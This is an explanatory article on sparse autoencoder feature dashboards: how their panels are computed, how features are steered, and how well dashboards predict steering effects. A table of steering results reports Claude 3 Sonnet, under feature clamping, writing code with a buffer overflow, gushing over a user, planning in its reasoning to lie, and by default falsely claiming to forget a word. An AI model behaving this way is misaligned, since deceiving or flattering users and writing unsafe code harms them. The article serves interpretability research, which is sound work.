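# Sparse autoencoder feature dashboards and whether they predict the effects of steering

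## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does steering one mean?

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few components drawn from a pool of thousands or millions. Researchers call these components features, and many seem to track something a person can name, such as a city or a kind of programming error. A feature dashboard is a page that summarises one feature, mainly by listing the passages on which it is most active, usually with a short label written by another language model. Steering a feature means changing its contribution while the model runs, to change what the model writes.

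People often read a feature's dashboard, decide what the feature is about, and then turn it up, expecting more of that subject in the output. Sometimes they get it. Since 2023, researchers have studied how often this happens and for which features.

### The model underneath

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the standard picture, in which each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Information moves only forward through the text. The vector at "bar" is therefore the same in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later.

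After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final token by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A fixed function turns the logits into probabilities, the model picks a next token, and the process repeats. Teaching notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, explain the unembedding step in detail.

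Single neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes, are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the vector space, so that one neuron takes part in many directions. The directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that superposition is useful only if each concept is rare enough to keep the interference low. That rarity also makes it possible, in principle, to recover the concepts from the vector.

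### The equations

Let x be the residual stream vector at one token. The SAE has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies σ, a function that sets low values to zero. The output a has one entry per feature. Entry a_i is the activation of feature i, which measures how strongly the feature is present at that token. The decoder then computes x̂, an approximation of x, by adding the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

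Training adjusts the matrices to reduce both the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between x and x̂, and a penalty on activity. The penalty is either the sum of the activations or the number of activations above zero. Without it the problem would have no useful answer, because with more features than dimensions there are endless ways to write the same vector as a sum. The penalty favours sums that use few features. The objective doesn't include the model's output or any other downstream effect of a feature. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because they could use the downstream effects afterwards as an independent check.

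For a sense of scale, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, which leaves a sizeable remainder. This remainder is the error term, e = x − x̂. It is real activity, and later layers use it, but no feature describes it. (Many features are also idle. In the largest SAE, about 65% never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.)

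### A feature has two vectors

Each feature has two directions. A row of W_enc determines when the feature becomes active, and a column of W_dec, called the decoder direction, is what the feature adds to the residual stream per unit of activation.

A feature's encoder vector is used to detect the feature, while its decoder vector is used only to represent it. Detection requires distinguishing the feature from similar ones, so training tilts the encoder vector away from them. Bricken and colleagues give the example of three features that respond to different kinds of base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. Their decoder vectors are close together, but their encoder vectors are further apart. In a replication published with the paper, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

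Top-activating texts on a dashboard are a product of the encoder. Steering, as the formulas below make plain, acts through the decoder.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the decoder direction d_i to the residual stream and let the rest of the model run:

x′ = x + c · d_i

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) uses this form. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) also use it in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, after rescaling d_i to length 1. This kind of steering doesn't use the encoder, and it adds the same vector at every token, whether or not the feature was already active there.

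Clamping instead fixes the activation at a chosen value α. Templeton and colleagues run the encoder, overwrite a_i with α, decode, and add the error term back unchanged. They do this for every input and at every token position. Since everything except feature i cancels, the procedure reduces to

x′ = x + (α − a_i) · d_i

So clamping is also a push along the decoder direction, but its size varies from token to token and is zero where the feature's activation already equals α. Although the encoder never produces a negative activation, α can be negative, in which case the feature's contribution points opposite to its decoder direction.

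Ablation removes the feature's contribution. It is clamping with α = 0:

x′ = x − a_i · d_i

Some researchers set the activation to a reference mean instead of zero to test how much the feature's departure from its usual level matters. Ablation to zero has no effect at tokens where the feature is already inactive, and most features are inactive at almost all tokens. Adding and clamping can activate a feature at those tokens.

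Researchers differ on whether to keep the error term, the part of the original vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Jørgensen and Hansen keep it unchanged, as does *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which accompanied a 2024 steering demo by the interpretability company Goodfire. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pass on only the decoder's output. The model then receives an imperfect reconstruction even with no steering, so any comparison with the unmodified model mixes the feature's effect with the effect of the reconstruction error.

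Steering strength has no common unit either, which makes numbers from different papers hard to compare.

- Templeton and colleagues state strength as a multiple of the highest activation that the feature itself reached over the SAE's training data, and typically try values between −10 and 10.
- Goodfire's demo used the same kind of yardstick, with the maximum taken over the texts behind the feature's label, but stopped at plus or minus one.
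- Arad and colleagues add a multiple of the highest activation that any feature reaches on the prompt, so their unit changes with the prompt.
- Jørgensen and Hansen clamp to raw activation values between 100 and 575, and choose the value separately for each feature.
- Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scale the push to the typical length of the residual stream vector. That length was about 1,577 in one model they studied (Qwen3-1.7B) and 35 in another (Llama-3.1-8B), so a push of 10 is close to the top of their range in Llama and negligible in Qwen.

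A feature's raw activation also means little without the length of its decoder direction, because halving the activation and doubling the length leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged. Templeton and colleagues therefore multiply the two and call the product the activation.

### A small example

In an invented example, a model's residual stream has two dimensions, and an SAE with three features is placed after the last layer, so only the unembedding step remains. At the current token, the residual stream vector is x = (2, 1). One feature's dashboard is full of texts about bridges. That feature has an encoder row of (0.2, 1), a bias of −0.4, and a decoder direction of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

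The feature's activation is 0.2 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 0.4 = 1. Suppose another feature, with decoder direction (1, 0), has activation 1.2, the third feature has activation 0, and the decoder bias is zero. The reconstruction is then (0.6, 0.8) + (1.2, 0) = (1.8, 0.8), and the error term is (0.2, 0.2).

Clamping the bridge feature to 4 raises its activation by 3 from its original value of 1. This adds three units of the decoder direction to the residual stream, giving (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4). We compute each token's logit by multiplying its output vector by the residual stream entry by entry and adding the products. The results for a vocabulary of three tokens are below, with probabilities in brackets.

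| Token | Output vector | No intervention | Feature clamped to 4 | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | (0, 2) | 2.0 (21%) | 6.8 (89%) | 0.4 (8%) |
| road | (2, −1) | 3.0 (58%) | 4.2 (7%) | 2.6 (71%) |
| soup | (1, 0) | 2.0 (21%) | 3.8 (4%) | 1.4 (21%) |

The causal effect of an intervention is the difference between the model's output with it and without it. Here, clamping the feature raises the logit for "bridge" by 4.8 and its probability by 68 percentage points, while ablating the feature lowers the same logit by 1.6. A feature has no single effect, because the result depends on how much the intervention changes the feature's activation, the text, and the output measured, which in real experiments may be a logit, the next-token probabilities or a rating of whole paragraphs.

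The logit for "soup" also rose, by 1.8, because its output vector is partly aligned with the decoder direction. Running the encoder again on the steered vector gives 3.76 instead of 4, because the encoder row and the decoder direction aren't perfectly aligned. Leaving out the error term would have given (3.6, 3.2) and a "bridge" logit of 6.4.

In this example, each unit of push raises "bridge" by exactly 1.6, which anyone can compute from the decoder direction without running the model. Dashboards list tokens ranked by this kind of calculation. But real SAEs usually sit in the middle of a model. Many nonlinear layers then process the pushed vector, so the effect on the output can be larger, smaller or different in kind. The dependable way to find the effect is to run the model with and without the push and compare the outputs.

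### The Golden Gate Bridge

One demonstration did much to establish the practice of reading a feature's dashboard and then steering with that feature. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker activations on other landmarks and similar bridges. It activated on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

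In May 2024 Anthropic put the steered model online for 24 hours. According to the company's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending ten dollars on the Golden Gate Bridge toll, and it answered a request for a love story with a tale about a car longing to cross the bridge in fog. When the software developer Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*).

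Templeton and colleagues interpreted each feature using only texts in which it was active, then steered it in conversations where it was inactive. The model's behaviour still matched the interpretation. They called this compelling evidence that their interpretations line up with how the model uses its features. It was compelling for the features they tested, but they had chosen the bridge feature and the others because they had straightforward interpretations, and they warned that these were not representative of the millions of other features.

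In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) teach readers to label each feature from the texts that activate it, then raise the activation of the one whose concept they want. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the standard protocol for interpreting SAE features as labelling them from their top-activating texts, then steering at one typical strength. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses a more automated version. It selects the features whose average activation increases most from neutral texts to texts that show a target behaviour, and builds its steering direction from their decoder vectors. No human reads a dashboard, but the method still relies on where a feature is active to predict what it will do.

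Bricken and colleagues wrote that in a good decomposition, people should be able to interpret both when a feature is active and the downstream effects of changing it, and that the two interpretations should be consistent, a requirement to be checked for each feature. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged in their methods notes that a feature could, in principle, respond reliably to something and have no function. A dashboard shows when a feature is active, while steering tests what happens when someone makes it active, often in text where it would otherwise have stayed at zero. The question is how well a feature's dashboard predicts the effects of steering it.

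## What does a feature dashboard show, and how is each part computed?

Neuronpedia, an open-source website that Johnny Lin created in 2023, hosts a large public collection of dashboards. By late 2026 visitors could search about 50 million features and similar vectors there, from models by Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and others. One page covers feature 33948 of an SAE that Goodfire trained on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It shows the feature's label ("how questions"), ten tokens with positive scores, ten with negative scores, and a firing density of 0.134%. A full page also has the texts on which the feature is most active, a histogram of its activations, a list of similar features, a field for testing new text, and a steering box.

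The layout goes back to Bricken and colleagues, who published dashboards in 2023 for every feature in 90 SAEs. Their pages showed activating texts, the feature's effect on the logits, and the change in the model's predictions after they ablated the feature. Templeton and colleagues released similar pages for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Outside Anthropic, the *sae vis announcement post* introduced a free library for making similar dashboards, which Neuronpedia was using extensively, according to a comment under the post. *SAEDashboard* is a later library based on the same code. Both libraries can also list the features that are most active on a given prompt.

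### Running a corpus through the model

The first step is to choose a corpus, a fixed collection of text. The software cuts it into prompts of a set length and runs each prompt through the language model as far as the SAE's layer. It then applies the SAE's encoder at every token to get the features' activations. This process reads the model's activity without changing it.

A full table of activations for a corpus of 122 million tokens and an SAE with 262,000 features would have about 32 trillion entries, nearly all of them zero. The software therefore works through the features in batches. For each feature, it needs to keep only the strongest examples, a sample of weaker ones, and some running counts. The number of prompts is a setting in *SAEDashboard*, and it varies a lot between Neuronpedia pages.

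| Page | Corpus | Prompts | Tokens in total | Firing density | Tokens where the feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, feature 33948 | Chatbot conversations (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | 10,000 of 128 tokens | 1.3 million | 0.134% | about 1,700 |
| Gemma 3 27B, feature 84955 | Chatbot conversations (LMSYS and OpenAssistant) | 238,145 of 512 tokens | 122 million | 0.000% | fewer than 610 |
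| A page that uses the Pile | Web pages, books, code and papers | 16,384 of 128 tokens | 2.1 million | 0.041% | about 860 |

The fourth and sixth columns are calculated from Neuronpedia's published settings, assuming that every prompt has its full length and that the density comes from the same texts. The Gemma feature isn't dead. Its density appears as 0.000% because the true figure rounds down to zero. On a corpus as small as the one for the Llama page, a feature this rare would be active on about six tokens at most. Its dashboard would be nearly empty, and any concept those tokens suggested could easily be a coincidence.

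Prompt length also limits what the dashboard can show. A 128-token prompt holds roughly a hundred English words, and most chatbot conversations open with a user's request, so a corpus of short prompts contains many questions but only the beginnings of answers. "How questions" may accurately describe where feature 33948 is active in such text, but this dashboard can't show whether the feature also becomes active later in a long answer.

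### The texts and the histogram

For the main panel, the software sorts the corpus by the feature's activation and takes the highest entries. It prints each one with some surrounding text and colours the tokens by activation. Bricken and colleagues displayed four tokens on either side of the active one. They drew only ten tokens from each context so that their sample of 100 million tokens covered many documents. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20 texts for each feature.

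Top examples can repeat the same text, so ten of them may provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. On Neuronpedia, for example, the strongest tokens for one Gemma 3 component include "locked" four times, from repeats of one phrase, and "time" twice, from two lines of what looks like the same computer log.

Even varied top examples are a small sample from the high end of a feature's activation range. A page showing the top 20 tokens for the Llama feature would include about 1% of the tokens on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues considered this a weakness of their earlier work, because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to only one when people look only at the top examples. They therefore divided the range between zero and the feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. Templeton and colleagues did much the same with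 what they called activation buckets.

Examples from the lower intervals can considerably change how a reader interprets a feature. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which is easy to check because a computer can recognise the characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 98% when the activation was above 5 and 25% when the feature was barely active. Someone who read only the top examples would conclude that the feature detects Arabic script and miss that most of its weakest activations are on other text.

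Most concepts can't be identified by their alphabet, so researchers need a judge to rate how well a feature's activations fit its interpretation. One member of the 2023 team rated 412 activation intervals on a scale with a maximum of 14, without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a feature's stronger intervals fitted its interpretation better than its weaker ones. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, and also found that weaker activations fitted less well. For example, their feature for transport infrastructure was strongly active on trains, tunnels and ferries, but its weak activations included instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

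There are several possible reasons for this. Activation may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE may have learned a direction slightly different from the one the model uses, or people's interpretation may be slightly wrong in ways that show up only in marginal cases. Templeton and colleagues didn't determine which reason was correct. They were not very worried about the weak range because the largest activations affect the model most. That is reasonable for a feature in its ordinary use, but it assumes that people have described the strong range correctly.

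The histogram shows how many tokens fall at each level of activation. It leaves out the zeros, which would otherwise dwarf everything else. The firing density puts the zeros back in:

density of feature i = (number of tokens with a_i > 0) / (number of tokens in the corpus)

In the 2023 SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 of 4,096 features were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers could make sense of almost none of these very rare features and came to regard them as an artefact of training. Low density is therefore a reason to suspect a feature, but it doesn't prove the feature is meaningless, since a larger SAE is supposed to find rarer concepts.

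### The same feature on a different corpus

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) shows how much the choice of corpus can matter. The researchers looked for the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences within one dataset often shared a simple pattern, but its top sentences in another dataset shared a different one. The same was true of combinations of neurons. The paper attributes this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to the fact that any common corpus covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

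These were not SAE features. SAE training penalizes activity, which should make the problem less severe, because a feature that is inactive on nearly everything has fewer chances to mean different things in different places. But the second cause applies to any dashboard, because the top-ranked examples depend on which examples were available to rank.

Templeton and colleagues collected their example texts from the Pile and from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and neither contained the chat format that people use with Claude. One feature, labelled "Dialogue speakers / assistants", has top examples from interviews, radio transcripts and lines by video game characters. When the researchers gave the model ordinary chat prompts, they found that this feature was active especially reliably, which nobody could have seen from its example texts. They came to suspect that it plays an important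 role in how the model represents itself as an assistant. Neuronpedia avoids this problem on its Llama and Gemma pages by using chatbot conversations, but these underrepresent other kinds of text, since people rarely paste novels or legal codes into a chatbot.

### Top logits

The two columns of tokens don't depend on the corpus at all. They come from multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix W_U:

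ℓ_i = W_U d_i

The result has one number for every token in the vocabulary. The dashboard lists the tokens with the highest numbers under "positive logits" and those with the lowest under "negative logits". The calculation is a form of the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of a model as though it had come from the end.

For the invented bridge feature, whose decoder direction was (0.6, 0.8), the three products are 1.6 for "bridge", 0.6 for "soup" and 0.4 for "road". Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences matter. Bricken and colleagues therefore shifted each feature's scores to have a median of zero. This changes the bridge feature's scores to 1.0, 0 and −0.2, which puts "road" in the negative column even though the feature raises its raw logit. The shifted scores are more useful because clamping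 the feature to 4 made "road" less likely.

A feature's two columns can look very different. Neuronpedia has a page for a Gemma 3 27B feature whose highest tokens are "plotly" (1.13), "mapbox" (0.70), "dash" (0.69) and "dropdown" (0.65). Plotly is a charting library and Dash is its tool for building web dashboards, so a reader could guess the feature's subject from these tokens without seeing any example text. The strongest negative score has a magnitude of only 0.46 and belongs to a fragment with no obvious connection to that subject.

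Feature 84955 in the same SAE has the label "dashboard development. managed dashboard projects", but Neuronpedia's list of its positive logits begins with "VIDED", "Resol" and "Resolved", and continues with a Korean word for clothes, "tidy" and the German word "ihren". The highest positive score is 0.41, and "billy", on the negative side, has a score of almost the same size, 0.42. The positive list looks like the result of chance. Even a random direction has ten highest-scoring tokens, and in a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands, some will line up with it by chance.

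A gap in scores distinguishes a real group of tokens from the rest. Bricken and colleagues plotted the scores of all tokens for the Arabic feature and found a large cluster at zero and a small, separate cluster at much higher scores. The small cluster consisted mainly of Arabic characters and fragments of those characters. They attributed the large cluster to interference between features that share the same space. A top-ten list doesn't show this distribution, but a reader can roughly infer it by comparing the sizes of the positive and negative scores.

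On another page, the label "documentation links and related topics" is misleading, even though both columns of logits make sense. According to Neuronpedia, the feature's positive logits are "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", while "official" and "documentation" are among its most negative. Perhaps the feature is active just after a link to documentation and raises the logits of the page titles that tend to come next. If someone read the label and turned the feature up to get more of the word "documentation", the direct effect would be to lower that word's logit.

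The token scores measure only a feature's direct effect on the output. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so for the "how questions" feature at layer 50, the calculation leaves out about 30 layers of processing. The feature's top tokens are a closing bracket followed by blank lines, "gig", "Hern" and "machine", with scores of 0.10 or less. These results may mean only that the feature works through the later layers and has little direct connection to particular words.

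Bricken and colleagues had an easier case because their model had a single layer and their SAE read the activity inside it. The path from a feature to the logits was nearly a straight multiplication, with one rescaling step that they approximated. They still noted that the scores could exaggerate a feature's importance. The scores might be too small to matter after multiplication by real activations, or the feature might be active only where other features had already made the favoured tokens very unlikely. They ruled out both possibilities for the Arabic feature by ablating it, which made the predictions of Arabic characters worse.

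### Similar features

The panel of similar features also comes from the SAE's weights. The software computes the cosine similarity between one feature's decoder direction and every other feature's, and lists the closest. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and features for tourist attractions in other countries were further still.

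This panel is useful because more than one feature often represents the same concept. The smallest of the three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. The page for any one of these eleven covers only part of what the model represents about the city. In the one-layer model, the main Arabic feature was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", in five places where the researchers expected it to be active. A second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

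Features with similar directions also have similar direct effects on the logits, because the same matrix multiplies both vectors. They may still be active on different tokens. In the 2023 SAE, for example, one feature for base64 text is active on single digits and another on the other characters, yet both predict nearly the same set of tokens.

### Automatic labels

People can't read the examples for millions of features, so a language model writes the labels. Most current methods build on one that OpenAI published for neurons in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The labelling model receives texts with each token's activation beside it and has to describe in a few words what the active tokens have in common.

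A model's explanation of a feature depends on which examples it is given. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 a set of 49 examples for each feature: ten from the highest activation interval, 24 from the rest of the range, five chosen at random, and ten in which the tokens that most strongly activate the feature appeared in contexts where the feature might not be active. The last ten were meant to help Claude distinguish a feature for "the" from a feature for "the" in texts about machine learning. Claude also received the feature's top and bottom logits.

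Neuronpedia's newer methods give the labelling model much less information. The method that produced the "how questions" label uses only the strongest activations, with 24 tokens of text around each, and the top ten logits. It includes no examples from the lower activation ranges and no near misses, so the labelling model has little evidence of whether a feature is broader than its top examples, or fails to activate on most of the texts that the label would cover.

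Methods also differ in whether they show the labelling model the logits. One method on Neuronpedia shows it only top tokens and texts. According to Neuronpedia, Lin changed the site's version of OpenAI's method in May 2025 to include the top positive logits and to ask for concise labels without phrases such as "phrases related to". A short label may therefore describe the texts that activate a feature, the tokens it promotes, or some mixture, and most labels don't indicate which. One exception is a label for a feature in GPT-2 Small, "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions", where the labelling model left in part of its working, which shows that it used the logits to reach "photo captions".

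Two labelling models can disagree about the same text. For feature 1 in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists the label "con" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" from GPT-4.1 nano. Both entries show the same text, about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". The first label describes a string of letters and the second a subject, so they imply different activations for almost any new sentence. Two models did agree on a Llama 3.1 8B feature, which they independently labelled "consciousness". At a visitor's request, GPT-5 gave the "how questions" feature a second label, "questions that ask for an explanation of how something works or functions." This is narrower than the first label, which also fits "How are you?"

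Some labels are broken. The component with four "locked" entries has a long passage of the labelling model's reasoning in place of a label, and the passage stops before reaching an answer. The same fault affected the 2023 pipeline, where about 13% of feature explanations included Claude's full reasoning because Claude had left out the marks around its final answer. Bricken and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between these longer explanations and the others.

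### Scoring a label

A label implies where a feature will be active, so researchers can test it on new text. In OpenAI's method, a model given the label but none of the examples predicts the feature's activation at every token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Bricken and colleagues used 60 new examples of nine tokens each, for a total of 540 predictions per feature. Half the examples came from across the feature's range. They thought OpenAI's mixture of top examples and random text made the test too easy for sparse features. These features are inactive on almost all random text, so that test mostly measures whether the label can separate strong activations from zero.

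Predicting a number for each token is also expensive. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its pipeline could label and score 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against about $200,000 for earlier methods. It relies on tests that need only a yes or a no:

- In detection, the scoring model reads the label and a set of passages, and picks out the passages in which the feature is active somewhere.
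- In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens highlighted, and the scoring model judges whether the highlights mark the tokens on which the feature is active.

A label that identifies the right subject but the wrong tokens can score well in detection and badly in fuzzing. For example, if a feature is active only on the full stop at the end of sentences about chess, the label "chess" would pick out the right passages but wouldn't indicate that the feature is inactive on the word "bishop".

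The results of both tests depend on which passages the researchers choose to compare. In a set of a million passages, for example, 100 might mention the Golden Gate Bridge and 900 might mention other bridges. Suppose a feature is active only on the first 100 and is labelled "bridges". The label's recall, the share of the feature's active passages that the label fits, is 100%. Its precision, the share of passages fitting the label on which the feature is active, is 10%. But a detection test with 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones would probably include no other bridges, so the label would get a perfect score. Researchers can address this by including near misses. Bricken and colleagues did so in 20 of their 60 test examples, which showed the tokens that most strongly activate a feature in other contexts.

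When Bricken and colleagues reweighted their examples to match how rarely features are active in natural text, random text received almost all the weight. A label could then do well by predicting zero activation nearly everywhere, and even a few false positives ruined the score of an otherwise good label. Many scores dropped close to zero.

Huang and colleagues (2023) checked the precision and recall of neuron labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They took the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL under OpenAI's method, and tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its label and on no others. Even the labels with the highest scores had high error rates, so a good correlation score does not guarantee an accurate label. They also intervened on the neurons and found that the labels had little or no value for predicting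 the effects. SAE features are easier to describe than neurons, so their labels should contain fewer errors.

A feature can have an excellent activation score even when the model has learned nothing that could use it. In the 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of their model's weight matrices, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. The median label score was higher for the shuffled model's features than for the real model's. Many of the shuffled model's features were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file", wherever it appeared, which made them very easy to describe and predict.

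The team's second test did distinguish the two models. They gave Claude each feature's label and 100 tokens, half from high in the feature's list of positive logits and half random, and asked which ones the feature should make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features of the real model and about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, for features of the shuffled model. So in the one-layer model, labels did carry information about a feature's direct effect on the next token. However, Claude had seen each feature's top ten logits when it wrote the label. The test left those ten out, but a label that drew on them would still make the others easier to predict.

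### Testing new text and steering

Two parts of the page let visitors run the model. In the first, they type a sentence and see how active the feature is on each token. These activations are computed the same way as those for the corpus. *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes an early version with a search across about 300,000 features of GPT-2 Small.

This makes it possible to look for counterexamples, which can't be found from a ranked list. Templeton and colleagues tested a feature this way after seeing that it was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. It was also active on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on misspellings in ordinary English, so it wasn't a general typo detector. These results fit a label such as "typos in code", but the feature was also active on code that divides by zero, which involves no misspelling.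 They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code.

The steering box is the only part of the page that changes the model's activity. The rest describes where the feature is active or how its weights line up with other weights. A visitor sets a steering strength and can also set the temperature and random seed, which control the randomness of the output. The site then generates text with the feature's decoder direction added, so the visitor can compare it with ordinary output. The 2023 dashboards had another panel based on intervening in the model, which used coloured underlines to mark tokens whose predictions changed when the feature was ablated. The current summary of Neuronpedia's feature pages doesn't list such a panel.

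| Panel | Kind of evidence | How the site or its software obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | Activations | Sorts the corpus by activation and takes the highest entries |
| Samples from lower ranges | Activations | Draws examples from intervals between zero and the maximum |
| Histogram and firing density | Activations | Counts the corpus tokens at each level of activation |
| Test on new text | Activations | Runs the encoder on the visitor's own sentence |
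| Automatic label | Activations, often with weights | Gives a language model the top examples and, in many methods, the top logits |
| Label score | Activations | Compares a model's predictions from the label with true activations |
| Top positive and negative logits | Weights | Multiplies the unembedding matrix by the decoder direction |
| Similar features | Weights | Compares decoder directions by cosine similarity |
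| Steering box | Intervention | Runs the model with the feature pushed up or down |

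## Do the texts that activate a feature tell you what steering it will do?

The texts that activate a feature often indicate what steering it will do, at least for features that researchers chose because the texts had an obvious theme. The texts and the effects of steering agree less when researchers measure several outcomes instead of only the one they expect. Steering can have no visible effect, an effect that is related to the texts' theme but different from it, or the expected effect along with others that nobody predicted.

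### Cases where the dashboard was right

Templeton and colleagues successfully steered many features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Some of the others are below, with steering strengths given as multiples of each feature's maximum activation.

| Feature | Texts that activate it | Strength | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit infrastructure | Trains, tunnels, bridges, ferries | 5 | Told a user to walk across a bridge to a nearby grocery store |
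| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities | 5 | Wrote code with a buffer overflow and failed to free memory |
| Sycophantic praise | Gushing compliments | 5 | Lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy or discreetness | Covert operations, keeping things quiet | 5 | Planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user |
| Dialogue speakers / assistants | Interviews, transcripts | −2 | Dropped its assistant persona and answered more like a person |
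| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | People torn between two options | 2 | Revealed a word that it had claimed to forget |

The code results are the most convincing because they are hard to explain as the model merely repeating words associated with a feature. When the researchers clamped the code error feature to a high value on a program without bugs, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug. With an extra prompt symbol at the end, the model also rewrote the code correctly, although this result was sensitive to the details of the prompt. Another feature is active on functions that add numbers. Clamping it on made the model treat code that did something else as if it performed addition.

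The last row of the table is a less clear match. A user asks the model to forget a word, which it can't do, and it normally claims to have done so. Someone who had read only texts about people facing dilemmas would probably predict that the feature makes the model hesitate rather than confess. Templeton and colleagues found the feature by checking what was active just before the model's untruthful answer, so they had evidence from the conversation as well as from the dashboard.

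The researchers usually found features by writing a prompt about a concept and looking at which features were most active on particular tokens, using the automatic labels as a guide. The top features were often about punctuation or syntax, so the researchers favoured features that were active on every prompt in a set and inactive on contrasting prompts. They also looked at the neighbours of interesting features. In some cases they ranked features by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much a feature affects the output, so the features they chose were already more likely to steer successfully. The strength needed to get interesting behaviour varied by feature and was typically outside the range the feature reached without steering. Because the researchers selected their features and tried a range of strengths, we can't estimate a success rate from these examples.

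Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce these results on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and automatic labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They began with a layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Steering it with a strength of 2 changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. A strength of −2 removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast staple grown mainly in Brazil, and the model called the staple "100% natural" instead.

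Steering with more abstract features also had the effects their activating texts suggested. A feature for regret and sadness made the model write a sorrowful continuation of a cheerful sentence about summer. Another, for "would have" and similar phrases, filled its answers with hypotheticals, even when the prompt was about photosynthesis. A feature for lists turned the photosynthesis answer into a list. The basic finding therefore holds beyond Anthropic's model and SAEs.

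### The expected effect, with others

In the 2024 paper, the dashboard for a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" was a good guide to the effect of steering on one prompt. The feature was active on texts about gender imbalances in professions, such as a remark that female nurses outnumber male ones by about ten to one. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it on and asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse, the model used female pronouns and discussed the history of nursing as a female-dominated profession.

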